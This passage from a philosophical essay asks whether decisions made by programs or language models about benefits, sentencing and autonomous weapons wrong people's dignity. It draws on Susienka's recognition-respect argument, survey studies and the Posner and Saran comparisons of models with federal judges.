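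Korsgaard's own examples provide a partial link, since many practical identities are social roles that no one can keep up alone. A woman who values herself as a foster mother cannot act as one if the agency turns her down. She keeps her integrity but loses the life in which that description of her was true. This loss is enough to support the third premise without the implausible claim that a fraud score can destroy a person's self.

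### A credit score, an old conviction and a profile one agrees with

A man may be refused a business loan because his credit score is too low. Few people think of creditworthiness as part of who they are, and a lender does not owe him a loan, so the first premise has little force here. The third has more, because without the loan he cannot open the shop he has planned for years. His score may be low because he missed payments in the year he nursed his dying father, even though he has paid every bill since. If one lender ignores this, he can try to persuade another, unless they all rely on the same score. The harm therefore depends largely on how many institutions use the same profile.

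A spent conviction is one that the law disregards after a certain time. The German case of 2019 raised a similar issue. According to FRA's summary, the complainant was convicted of murder in 1982 and left prison in 2002. By then, according to Inside Privacy's *German Constitutional Court Reshapes Right to Be Forgotten*, the magazine *Der Spiegel* had put its archive online, including articles that gave his full name. He argued that these articles endangered his return to society. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that people have a chance to start again only if matters can stay in the past. It nevertheless refused to let him decide alone what others should remember, and it considered ways to keep the articles in the archive but out of searches for his name.

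This case fits the argument better than the loan does. The man objects that his record leaves out what he has made of himself since his conviction. He cannot object that it describes other people, because it is a true record of something he did. An employer whose program rejects everyone with a conviction also ignores what he has done since. But the employer could set the program to ignore convictions after a certain number of years, and it would do so more reliably than a manager who had already read the file.

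The wrong is harder to identify when someone agrees with the profile. Bygrave imagines a person who asks a bank's automated service about a loan and is pleased with the offer, although the program ignored facts about his life that would have earned him better terms. He is content only because he does not know this. By contrast, a woman whom an employer's program rates as unsuited to sales might know all the facts and agree. The employer gave her opinion no weight, but it did not deny her anything she wanted, so it wronged her only slightly, if at all. Defenders of the argument may reply that such ratings shape people's opinions of themselves, which is sometimes true. But defenders who explain away every case of agreement this way also fail to take people's accounts of themselves seriously.

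### Paper files and false accounts

Long before computers, people had reputations in their villages and employers kept files on them. Some of those files followed people for life without their ever seeing them, which was also wrong according to this argument. Software makes the problem larger. Bygrave observed in 2000 that institutions had mostly assessed people on data collected from them for the purpose, and he expected institutions to rely increasingly on other organisations' databases, with no input from the person. With an application form, applicants supply at least some of the information themselves. In 2019 the German judges added that online information does not fade as print did, and that complete strangers can find it and combine it with other data.

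A more serious difficulty is that people lie about themselves and deceive themselves, especially when money is at stake. Maria has no special authority over what she did. If she says she never hid income, the office should check her wage records. She has more authority over her commitments, because she can make them true, though the office need not take her word for those either.

Maria's account has weight as long as it can change the outcome. If she writes that her landlord sold the building, the office could ask for proof of the sale before it stops her benefit, and it might still conclude that she cheated. A language model could make the same request and act on the reply. The argument from self-constitution therefore counts against deciding from a profile alone, whether a person or a program decides. It supports a right to a human decision only if considering someone's account involves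 something a program cannot do.

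## Human dignity and being judged by a machine

Even if a language model took full account of Maria's letter, many critics would object to letting it decide, because they think a machine's judgment offends her dignity. They mean the intrinsic dignity that all human beings share equally. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with status dignity, such as the dignity of a high office or a composed manner, which some people have more of than others. The critics' objection succeeds only if people's equal standing requires something that no program can provide.

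### Four accounts of equal standing

Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" allows people to use each other as means, provided they also treat each other as ends. Maria uses her landlord for housing and he uses her for rent, for example, and neither wrongs the other. Kant also contrasted dignity with price. Unlike anything that has a price, a person has dignity and cannot be replaced by an equivalent.

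The housing office knows that its threshold stops payments to some honest people. A Kantian would ask whether Maria could agree to such a rule. She could probably agree to let inspectors occasionally investigate honest people, since she too needs the benefit system to stay solvent. It is much harder to see why she would agree to lose her rent money before anyone had checked her claim.

In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that dignity used to mean high rank, and that modern societies extended this rank to everybody rather than abolishing it. On this view, a court now owes an ordinary defendant the kind of attention a nobleman could once demand, which includes letting him speak and treating his view as worth hearing. Maria's office treated her as people once treated their inferiors, by announcing its decision without expecting her to have anything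 to say.

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect in a 1977 paper. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, and people earn different amounts of it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight in one's decisions to the fact that someone is a person. A judge who thinks a defendant is a scoundrel still owes him full recognition respect.

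Under the "object formula" in German constitutional law, the state violates human dignity if it makes a human being a mere object of its action. Orwat explains that the Federal Constitutional Court held this in 1969, in a case about a compulsory household survey, which it upheld. The following year the court conceded that the formula gives only general guidance, because people are often objects of the law in that they must obey it whatever their interests. The court therefore also asks whether the state's treatment fundamentally calls into question a person's quality as a subject. Orwat cites the legal scholar Höfling's suggestion that, where people depend on an authority, one should check whether other safeguards still secure their standing as subjects. A chance to contest the score before her payment stopped might be enough of a safeguard for Maria, even if a program made the first decision.

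All four accounts give reasons to object to what Maria's office did. None of them explicitly requires a human to decide, and the Kantian and German accounts seem to allow a program to decide if the rule is fair and there is a proper appeal.

### Susienka's argument about the person judged

Susienka builds her case for a human decision on recognition respect. She is concerned with grave decisions by people who already have duties towards the person concerned, such as a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor deciding on a patient's treatment. The half of her argument that concerns the person judged can be set out as follows:

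1. Someone who faces a grave decision of this kind has a claim to recognition respect from those who make it.
2. They show that respect only if a moral agent endorses the decision for this particular person, aware of what it means for this person's life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".
3. A machine cannot do this, and an official who merely reports a machine's output does not do it either.
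4. Therefore, when a machine settles such a decision, nobody shows the person the respect that he or she has a claim to. This degrades the person even if the decision is correct.

Susienka separates this complaint from the worry that nobody will answer for mistakes, since hers applies even when there is no mistake. She also argues that officials who hand over such decisions degrade themselves. She considers the reply that AI judges would treat everyone as equals if every defendant got one, and answers that they would treat everyone the same without recognising anyone. That seems right as far as it goes, because a government that opened everybody's letters would also treat people alike.

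### Speed cameras, tax bills and a lottery

Being judged by a machine does not always degrade people, and Susienka limits her claim to high-stakes decisions. When a speed camera catches a speeding car and a program matches the number plate to an owner, who is then fined, the owner may be annoyed, but few people would call this degrading. The stakes are low, the limit was on a sign, and the fine implies nothing about anyone's character. An automatic tax assessment is similar, since it applies published rates to a person's own income.

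High stakes alone do not explain the difference, however. A tax bill can bankrupt a shopkeeper even if a program calculated it correctly from her own figures. It would not help her much if an official endorsed the sum, fully aware of what it meant for her. But she may well want a human to decide whether to give her time to pay.

A lottery is an even harder case for the second premise. In December 1969 American officials drew birthdays out of a jar to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for the Vietnam War. Lives depended on the draw, and nobody considered what it meant for any particular man. Yet drawing lots is a familiar way of treating people as equals, even if one objects to the war or the draft. It does not degrade the losers, because it involves no judgment of them.

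These cases suggest a narrower premise, that people have a claim to a moral agent's endorsement when a grave decision assesses them, for example as dishonest, dangerous or undeserving. This covers criminal sentences and the office's accusation of fraud against Maria. It probably does not cover a program that reads a scan and recommends an operation, although medicine is one of Susienka's main examples. A patient may want a doctor who understands what the operation means for her, but the program has not judged her as a person.

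### What endorsing a decision takes

The demand for endorsement is also hard for human officials to meet. A caseworker who closes forty files a day is unlikely to think about what each decision means for the claimant's life. If she does not, she fails, on Susienka's premises, to show recognition respect, just as the program does. Susienka accepts something close to this when she says that respect also fails where responsibility is so diffuse that nobody notices having it. A city that took her argument seriously would have to give its caseworkers fewer files, because putting them back in charge with the same workload would achieve little.

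The endorsement can matter even if Maria would receive the same letter either way, because how someone reaches a decision can wrong a person without any visible effect. A man who promises to read his late friend's manuscript before throwing it away, and then throws it away unread, has failed his friend even if the manuscript was worthless. It is still reasonable to give how the decision was reached less weight than whether Maria can pay her rent.

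The third premise is that a machine cannot show respect. Susienka grants that many AI systems are agents in a basic sense, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. She denies that they can take up a responsibility or recognise anybody, because they do not share the self-consciousness, emotions or vulnerability of the people they judge. Darwall's 1977 definition of respect requires giving proper weight to a fact in deliberation, and does not obviously require any of those traits. A language model with suitable instructions might meet it. The model could refuse to stop Maria's payment before she had answered, on the ground that she is a person and not merely a risk.

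Darwall's later work helps Susienka more, because it describes respect as accepting another person's authority to make demands and to hold one to account. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) use a relational account of this kind to argue that chatbots imitate the way people talk to each other but lack the moral and rational capacities that respect between persons requires. If the model writes to Maria that it understands how worrying this must be, its sentence is one a considerate official might write, but the model takes on no obligation to her. It is an open question whether future systems could take on such obligations, and Susienka is more confident about the answer than her evidence allows.

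If a machine cannot show respect, it presumably cannot show disrespect either. A person who feels insulted by a program is then mistaken about who insulted them. Maria's complaint is against the people at the housing office, who decided that a program was good enough for her.

### Insult and custom

The European rule of 1995 applied only to decisions with legal or otherwise significant effects. In his commentary on the rule, Bygrave suggested that one such effect might be the insult to a person's integrity and dignity in "the simple fact of being judged by a machine". He wrote that the insult would arise at least where people had no reasonable expectation of an automated decision, or where there was no reasonable justification for one. He added that the person's own sense of injury would count in law only to the extent that a considerable number of others thought it reasonable.

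Bygrave's conditions make the insult depend partly on custom, and customs change. Few people take offence at a cash machine now, though a bank customer in 1950 might have found it cold. If people come to expect programs to decide on benefits, they may stop minding. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further and defines dignity itself as a weighty form of recognition respect that an entity has through a collectively conferred status. On this view, treating someone with dignity is a social practice that requires considerable knowledge of context, and a system that handles a human being as a biometric signal replaces this practice with a technical check.

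Custom settles how people express respect, such as whether they bow or shake hands, but not whether they owe it. Segregated buses degraded Black passengers in the American South even though those passengers had every reason to expect them. Likewise, claimants who have got used to a fraud program are no longer surprised by it, but it may still degrade them.

What a machine decision expresses also depends on who gets one. Suppose the city assigns a caseworker to every business that applies for a grant but has a program decide housing claims. Its officials would then be ranking people, even if they did not intend to, and on Waldron's account equal dignity rules that out. A speed camera does not have this problem because it photographs speeding drivers regardless of rank. The unequal treatment gives Maria a reason to object that does not depend on what a machine can feel, though the city could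 meet her objection by using a program for businesses too.

### Whether people feel more respected by humans

Human officials can humiliate people in ways that a program cannot. In the 1960s, American welfare workers searched mothers' homes at night to find out whether a man was living there. Someone who has been treated this way may prefer a machine that never sneers at her. Susienka accepts that people with a history of biased treatment might want an AI judge, and she would not stop them from having one. Her argument therefore better supports giving people a choice than banning AI judges.

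For *AI Decision Making with Dignity* (2022), Bankins, Formosa and colleagues recruited 638 North American adults and kept the 446 who passed all their attention checks. Each participant imagined working for a fictitious firm and read up to three short scenarios about hiring, training, work allocation, bonuses, promotion or dismissal. In every scenario, either a manager or an "AI algorithm" analysed the same data about the employee and decided for or against them. Participants then rated, among other things, whether the decision-maker had treated them with dignity and whether it had treated them like an object. The main analysis used 759 complete sets of answers.

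| Decision | Respectful treatment (1–5) | Treated like an object (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | Suitable decision-maker (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, favourable | 3.88 | 2.53 | 3.78 | 5.49 |
| AI, favourable | 3.29 | 3.42 | 3.31 | 4.41 |
| Manager, unfavourable | 3.06 | 3.05 | 2.98 | 4.55 |
| AI, unfavourable | 2.92 | 3.62 | 2.72 | 3.54 |

When the decision went in their favour, participants felt more respected by a manager than by an AI. When it went against them, the difference was only 0.14 points and not statistically significant. They felt more respected by an AI that decided in their favour than by a manager who decided against them. But they felt more like objects when an AI made the decision, whatever the result. They felt this more strongly when an AI favoured them than when a manager turned them down.

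These results give Susienka's argument mixed support. She is mainly concerned with decisions that go badly for someone, such as a long sentence or a refusal of treatment, and in those cases the human did not measurably increase how respected people felt. But the human did better throughout on whether people felt like objects, which is close to the German complaint.

The participants' written comments show how much the result affected their judgment. People with a favourable decision often praised it for using relevant data, while people with an unfavourable one often called the same data flawed or incomplete. Complaints of disrespect made up 7.9% of the themes in comments on unfavourable AI decisions and 6.1% in comments on unfavourable decisions by managers. Participants complained of bias more often when a manager had decided. About 13% of the themes in comments on the AI's decisions, against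 less than 4% for managers, were that the decision-maker had shown neither respect nor disrespect, or had been neither fair nor unfair. Some participants wrote that an algorithm cannot do either, which is Susienka's third premise.

These scenarios were all imaginary, and the studies date from before most people had used a chatbot that could explain itself in prose. More recent work also suggests that people feel like objects when a machine judges them. CUHK Business School reports three online experiments by Choi Sungwoo, Shin Hyejo and Kim Hyunsu, in which nearly 700 people imagined that either an AI or a human was deciding on their promotion or performance review. In all three, people reacted more negatively to the AI. Choi attributes this to employees feeling that the AI treats their characteristics as numbers.

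*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) covers benefits, which are closer to Maria's situation. The researchers asked 987 people in the United States, a fifth of whom said they were welfare claimants, to choose between public servants, who would take eight weeks, and an AI program, which would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more people. Those who answered from their own point of view accepted, on average, a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week saved. Claimants were more averse to the program than other people. The study measured preferences, not whether people felt respected, so claimants may simply have been more afraid of a wrongful rejection. Even so, officials who have never needed benefits have reason not to assume that claimants share their view of a faster program.

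Surveys cannot show whether a machine decision actually degrades anyone, because people can feel respected by a charming official who never opened their file, or insulted by a fair refusal.

### Is dignity too vague?

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept, because in medical ethics it means only respect for persons or for their autonomy. Rueda and colleagues extend this criticism to AI. Writers have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly, and the European Union's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it. They argue that the word often stands in for a more precise objection, such as discrimination or the loss of human contact. They also note that if intrinsic dignity is inviolable, then strictly speaking no machine can damage it. They accept the charitable reading that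 such damage means someone treating a person as though the person had no dignity.

Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, claim to refute anyone who doubts that dignity exists by asking whether he could rationally consent to being beheaded merely for his skin colour or beliefs. He will say no, and in their view any sincere reason he gives appeals to his own dignity. But he could just as sincerely answer that he enjoys being alive. Their theory also bases dignity on certain mental capacities and concludes that some human beings who permanently lack the necessary biology do not have it. A benefits office deals with people who have severe brain damage, and an account that leaves them out is a poor basis for everyone's equal standing.

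Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, answer Rueda by comparing dignity to socioeconomic status. Income, education and occupation together make up that status, but none of them can replace it. In the same way, they argue, autonomy, equality and fairness contribute to dignity but can't substitute for it. This is a good reason to measure dignity as well as its components, but an office with a poor dignity score would still need to know which component was missing. More usefully, they propose that writers say which kind of dignity they mean, and whether they are discussing what designers do to convey respect or how the people affected feel. Bankins measured those feelings, while Susienka makes a claim about what decision-makers owe.

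Others defend the word "dignity" for its role in public life. Santa Clara University's *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics* points out that it appears near the beginning of the United Nations Charter and has helped hold the international order together since the Second World War. Rueda's group complain that dignity stops conversations, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats this as its purpose, since people appeal to dignity to rule out certain justifications altogether. That is useful when someone proposes to torture a prisoner for information, but less useful in a housing office, where people have to discuss how many honest claimants a fraud check may inconvenience.

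Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2024), in *Digital Dignity*, call dignity a "shibboleth", an idea with great moral force and no clear content, but they show how to make it more exact. They borrow a distinction between condition dignity, which is roughly a person's basic well-being, and status dignity, which they use to mean a person's equal worth (Rueda's group use the term for rank). Maria lost both kinds of dignity. A program that paid every eligible family within a day would improve the families' condition, but according to Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley, the state can still diminish people's equal status by using their data without explicit consent to judge whether they qualify.

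Macklin is right that using the word "dignity" doesn't settle the question by itself. Susienka could drop the word and still argue that nobody who understood what the decision meant for Maria ever took responsibility for it. People can examine that specific complaint without first agreeing on a theory of dignity.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. If a machine's decision about a person can ever be degrading in itself, a decision to kill should be the clearest example, because no decision is more serious and the victim cannot appeal.

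The South African lawyer Christof Heyns made that case as the United Nations expert on unlawful killings. In a 2013 report, he called on states to suspend the development and use of such weapons until they had agreed on rules. He argued that a human being should make the decision to kill and bear the burden of each death. In later writing, he said that a machine that decides when to use force reduces people to objects, and that its victims have no chance to appeal to their attacker's humanity. His argument has the same structure as Susienka's argument about prison sentences.

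The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied that dignity belongs to individuals and that we should consider the victim's point of view. It makes no difference to someone under bombardment whether a pilot or a program released the bomb. War has never met Heyns's standard. An artillery crew shells a position without considering what the deaths will mean for the particular soldiers in it, and the law of war allows this. If such killing does not violate the soldiers' dignity, Birnbacher argues, replacing the crew with a machine cannot turn it into a violation. Rueda and colleagues are also sceptical of the dignity argument, and suspect that campaigners favour it partly because it stirs strong emotions.

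Birnbacher's comparison works for a weapon that attacks a tank or a gun position. It is less convincing for one that analyzes the movements and phone use of people in a town, infers that a certain man is a fighter, and kills him. Artillery fire, like the draft lottery, involves no judgment about any individual. The second weapon assesses a man from a profile, as Maria's office did, and then acts before he can say it is mistaken. Here the dignity argument adds something to the ordinary concern about errors, because the man has a complaint even if he was a fighter.

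A decision can violate human dignity even when a human makes it with full awareness of its gravity. In 2006 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that the law violated the constitution because the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects to save others, even if the passengers were about to die anyway.

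Brownsword, in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, takes a position between the two. He thinks autonomous weapons might indirectly diminish respect for dignity and the right to life, and he recommends that international bodies monitor smart machines without banning their development. The issue therefore depends partly on evidence about how armies and societies change once they have such weapons.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked them to conclude a binding agreement by 2026 prohibiting weapons that operate without human control. The General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations. Meanwhile a group of government experts, which decides by consensus, worked on the elements of a possible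 agreement, with a report due at the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group's drafts have centred on human judgement and control appropriate to the context. Heyns wanted more than this standard, which a commander could arguably meet by limiting the area and duration of an attack, without anyone considering each person the weapon kills.

### Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church has taken a firmer position than most governments. It teaches that human beings have dignity because God created them in his image, so no one can lose that dignity through illness or crime. In 2024 Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture repeated this in *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence issued with his approval in January 2025.

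The note also says that only humans are truly moral agents, and that decisions about a patient's treatment, with the weight of responsibility they carry, must stay with humans. This resembles Susienka's idea of moral weight, though the note bases it on a religious view of the person. On scoring people by their behaviour or history, the note quotes Francis's warning against identifying a unique person with a set of data. He was particularly worried that institutions would use people's past conduct to deny them the chance to change, and that algorithms would leave no room for compassion, mercy and forgiveness.

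His successor, Leo XIV, returned to the subject in May 2026 with an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. *A.I. and the human person* (Massaro, 2026) describes the pope's judgments on the technology's promises and risks as measured.

People who don't share the Church's theology can still see the point about mercy. A judge shows mercy when she could justly impose a penalty but chooses to reduce it. If a city programmed its system to overlook every first offence, claimants would benefit from a more lenient rule rather than from mercy. Someone who asks for mercy is asking another person to make an exception, and hopes that person knows what it is like to need one.

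## Whether a judge must share the life of the judged

People who hope for mercy from someone who knows what it is like to need it may also accept a stricter rule, that only a being who could be in another person's position may judge that person. No program could meet this rule, however good its decisions, because nobody can evict or imprison a program.

### Weizenbaum's refusal

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defended a similar position in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had asked what judges know that we could not tell a computer,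 and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought even asking the question was obscene. He held that we should not give certain tasks to computers, even if they can do them.

He reasoned that people come to understand each other by living a human life, in which they have bodies, depend on their parents and lose people they love. A computer faces none of this in the way a human does, so he concluded that its intelligence will always be alien to human concerns and that people should keep the tasks that require wisdom.

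Weizenbaum may have meant that an alien intelligence would decide badly. In that case, better machines could prove him wrong, and language models are already less alien than he expected because they have learned from human writing. But if he meant that we should refuse even a machine that decides well, he needed to explain why it matters to defendants how a judge came to understand them.

### Judging someone whose place one could take

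Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer such an explanation. They expect machines to outperform human experts eventually, so they look for a defence of human judgment that does not depend on machines making mistakes. Their principle, role-reversibility, is that in a democracy those who make decisions about others should be liable to face such decisions themselves. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example of role-reversibility is the criminal jury. Jurors who convict a man of theft for keeping a wallet he found live under the same law, so they can think "there but for the grace of God go I", and their verdict is an act of self-government.

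The Oxford legal philosopher John Tasioulas makes a more cautious case in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He argues that debates about AI judges focus on whether their decisions conform to the law and neglect the value of the process, including reciprocity between judge and judged. On this view, a trial is partly a relationship between people who live under the same law. Tasioulas does not rule out replacing judges with machines.

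Suppose a city appoints a housing judge who has a guaranteed fortune and lifelong immunity from prosecution, so she can never be poor or accused. Training and a court of appeal could correct any carelessness with other people's rent, but the city would still be divided into people who judge and people who are judged. A program, however, does not belong to a ruling class and gains nothing from its position. Accordingly, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility, the principle that judges should be subject to judgment themselves, serves further ends that AI judges might achieve in other ways. Role-reversibility may be necessary only while the judges are human.

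Role-reversibility is also too strict if it means that judges must be able to face the same decision themselves. Judges in deportation cases are normally citizens, who can't be deported, and men decide cases about discrimination against pregnant women. A looser version would require only that the judge could have been born into the other person's position. Every program fails that test, but every human passes it, even the immune judge, who would share with Maria only the capacity to be hungry or afraid.

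### Lived experience and shared vulnerability

Some philosophers think this fact is what matters. In a passage that Susienka quotes from *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow writes that "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not". A claim about the boiling point of alcohol has the same force whoever makes it. But if someone tells a bereaved father to forgive the driver who killed his son, it matters whether the speaker has ever had anything to forgive. Sparrow concludes that a machine can only imitate ethics because it has no life behind its words.

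Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons cannot make moral judgments. By Susienka's account, they listed several abilities that such judgment might require: adjusting principles and opinions about cases until they fit together, seeing certain facts as moral considerations, using moral imagination, and having moral experiences that feel a certain way. They held that machines cannot have any of these abilities, even in principle. That claim now looks too broad, since a language model can revise a principle when someone gives it a counterexample and can describe in detail what an eviction would do to a child. The claim is most plausible for feeling, but its defenders would still have to show that good judgment requires feeling.

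Susienka adds that people's shared vulnerability can lead to compassion. Even if a machine could bear the moral weight of a decision, she doubts that people should pass it to an agent that lacks the obligations humans have to one another.

A human judge without empathy can serve as a test of these views. She has learned from books and colleagues what hurts people, gives it the proper weight and always decides well. She could go to prison herself, so she meets the demand for role-reversibility, but she feels nothing when other people suffer. Maria would have little reason to object if this judge decided whether her income was below the legal limit. A man has more reason to object if the judge sentences him to ten years and tells him that his crime was appalling, because she is not appalled. Still, courts have surely had judges like her, and nobody proposes to reopen their cases for that reason.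 Empathy may make someone a better judge, but people do not need it to have the right to judge.

### Volokh's test

The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks that questions about what a judge is like are irrelevant. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes to evaluate an AI judge by its opinions. A program and, say, ten average judges would write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would rate them without knowing who wrote which. If the program persuaded the panel at least as well as the average judge did, it would be good enough for the job.

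Volokh answers the demand for lived experience by comparing judging to translation. If a program's translations of poetry move readers, they have no reason to care that the program feels nothing. Likewise, he wants compassionate judgments, whether or not the judge feels compassion. The panel can rate opinions for compassion if it likes. He admits that an AI judge cannot be sincere, because it has no real views, but points out that human judges often do not know why they reached a decision. He would allow an all-human council to review the few cases that turn on a society's deepest values.

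Even if a machine's reasons persuaded every expert who read them, that would not show that it had the facts right. An opinion that Maria hid her wages may be convincing only because it leaves out the bank statement that clears her. Volokh partly accepts this, since he limits the test of persuasion to questions of law and its application, and says that fact-finding needs a different test. He also suggests that the program draft the best argument for each result and choose the most persuasive one, but this risks favoring the side that is easier to argue for, even when it is wrong.

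Volokh's test is still a good answer to the claim that machines will always write wooden or heartless opinions, because it lets people check. It does not answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who would object to the machine even if its opinions were the best. Volokh treats a judge's oath and sense of responsibility only as means to fair and sound results. The dispute is about whether they are also part of what a defendant is owed, and the panel's ratings cannot settle that.

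### Language models in the judge's seat

In *Judge AI* (2026, first released in January 2025), Posner and Saran compared a language model with real judges by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The case was closely modelled on that of a general convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia by supporting the army that committed them. The main legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that the defendant had directed his support specifically at the crimes.

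The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant's character. The precedent was an earlier decision that either required this proof, which favoured the general, or did not. Some participants read about a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others about a Serb who mocked the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table gives the estimated effect of each change, in percentage points, on the share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

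| Change in the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent favours the defendant instead of the prosecution | +15 | −32 | −22 |
| Defendant is unsympathetic instead of sympathetic | +35 | +1 | −6 |

The judges responded to the defendant's character, and their apparent response to precedent may have been chance. GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent, not character. When the precedent went against the sympathetic general, GPT-4o upheld his conviction all 25 times, while only 40% of the judges did. No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons. Posner and Saran also told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and instructed it to take sympathy into account. Its response mentioned the general's work for reconciliation but treated that work as irrelevant.

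They repeated the experiment with six newer models. Llama 4 Scout consistently favoured the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4.1 did so at one of two settings for randomness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him at one setting. The other three, including Gemini 3 Pro, showed no effect. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the signs of good character because it worked from summaries, but it read summaries only of the trial judgment and the precedent. It read in full the statement of facts and the briefs, which contained the details about character.

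In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the same researchers gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had decided. A woman was terribly injured in a car accident, and the court had valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judges had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap. Some versions of the case required a strict rule that pointed to the place of the accident, and others a looser standard that usually pointed to the state where both parties lived. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the answer that the experimenters counted as correct, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. The judges chose it 52% of the time. This time the judges, too, were not measurably affected by sympathy for either party.

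The judges seemed to dislike the cap, applying it in 31% of their decisions although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suspect that many thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of that sum. They also doubt that the looser standard allows only one answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

### Whether sympathy makes a better judge

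Posner is inclined to side with the human judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in an April 2026 lecture he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He reasons that a model that decides as students do is probably worse than a professional. This inference is weak because the experiment did not test running a trial or assessing witnesses, the skills in which students lack experience. Students may well be better than judges at ignoring what the law says is irrelevant.

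In the war crimes case, the judges' sympathy looks like a fault. The question was whether the general had aided the crimes, and his later regret has little bearing on that. The sympathetic defendant was also a Croat and the other a Serb, so the judges may have been responding partly to nationality. Because they left sympathy out of their reasons, the losing side could not have argued against it.

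Their reluctance to apply the cap is easier to defend. The experiment took place in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap as unconstitutional. Susienka, drawing on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, argues that people who must apply a law to particular cases keep asking whether it is a good law. A court that only applied the rules as it found them would not ask this. However, the Kansas court rejected the cap openly and gave reasons that others could challenge, whereas a judge who avoids it by choosing another state's law may be hiding the real reason. GPT-4o and two Llama models also tended to avoid the cap, so this tendency is not unique to humans.

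Sentencing leaves more room for sympathy, because a judge can properly consider remorse and hardship. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. This favours the models if the differences between judges are arbitrary. But a program that always gave the average sentence would score perfectly on this measure, even where one judge had seen a good reason for leniency that the others missed. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that mercy is essential to humane law and impossible to automate even in principle. A model could still give shorter sentences to people who are sorry, whether or not that counts as mercy.

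### Condemnation and entitlement

The best case for a human judge rests on what punishment means. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out in 1965 that punishment expresses condemnation, while other penalties do not. A fine may take the same sum from someone as a tax, but the fine also marks what he did as wrong. People who condemn someone hold him to a standard that also binds them, which is why criticism from a hypocrite is annoying even when it is accurate. The law against burglary does not bind a program, so if a program alone sentences a burglar, the only people who could be condemning him are lawmakers and designers who never considered his case.

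A state can form a view of a particular person only if someone forms it on the state's behalf. This matters because one might object that it is the state that condemns the burglar, and that it can do so through a program as well as through a printed letter. The letter conveys a judge's judgment if she has considered the case, but it is hard to say whose condemnation it conveys if nobody has.

This argument requires less of a judge than role-reversibility or empathy does. The judge who feels nothing qualifies because the law binds her too, but the judge with lifelong immunity does not, because nobody can hold her to it. A human judge may also use a machine's draft, as long as she considers the case and comes to agree with the draft. She should be able to do this quickly if the draft's reasons are as persuasive as Volokh imagines. The same reasoning applies to other decisions that condemn people,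 such as expelling a student for cheating or stopping Maria's benefit for fraud.

The argument that a judge must share the life of the judged does not cover whether Maria's income is below the legal limit, because the answer condemns nobody. The reason for having a human judge is weaker for such questions and concerns knowledge. An official who has lived on benefits may know that a cleaner with four employers will have irregular earnings, or that people who are being evicted miss deadlines. But many officials do not know this, and claimants could teach it to a program's designers. In routine cases, role-reversibility matters more for the people who make the rules. City councillors might have chosen a higher threshold than 0.65 if the program had also checked their expense claims.

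## Being heard and being given reasons

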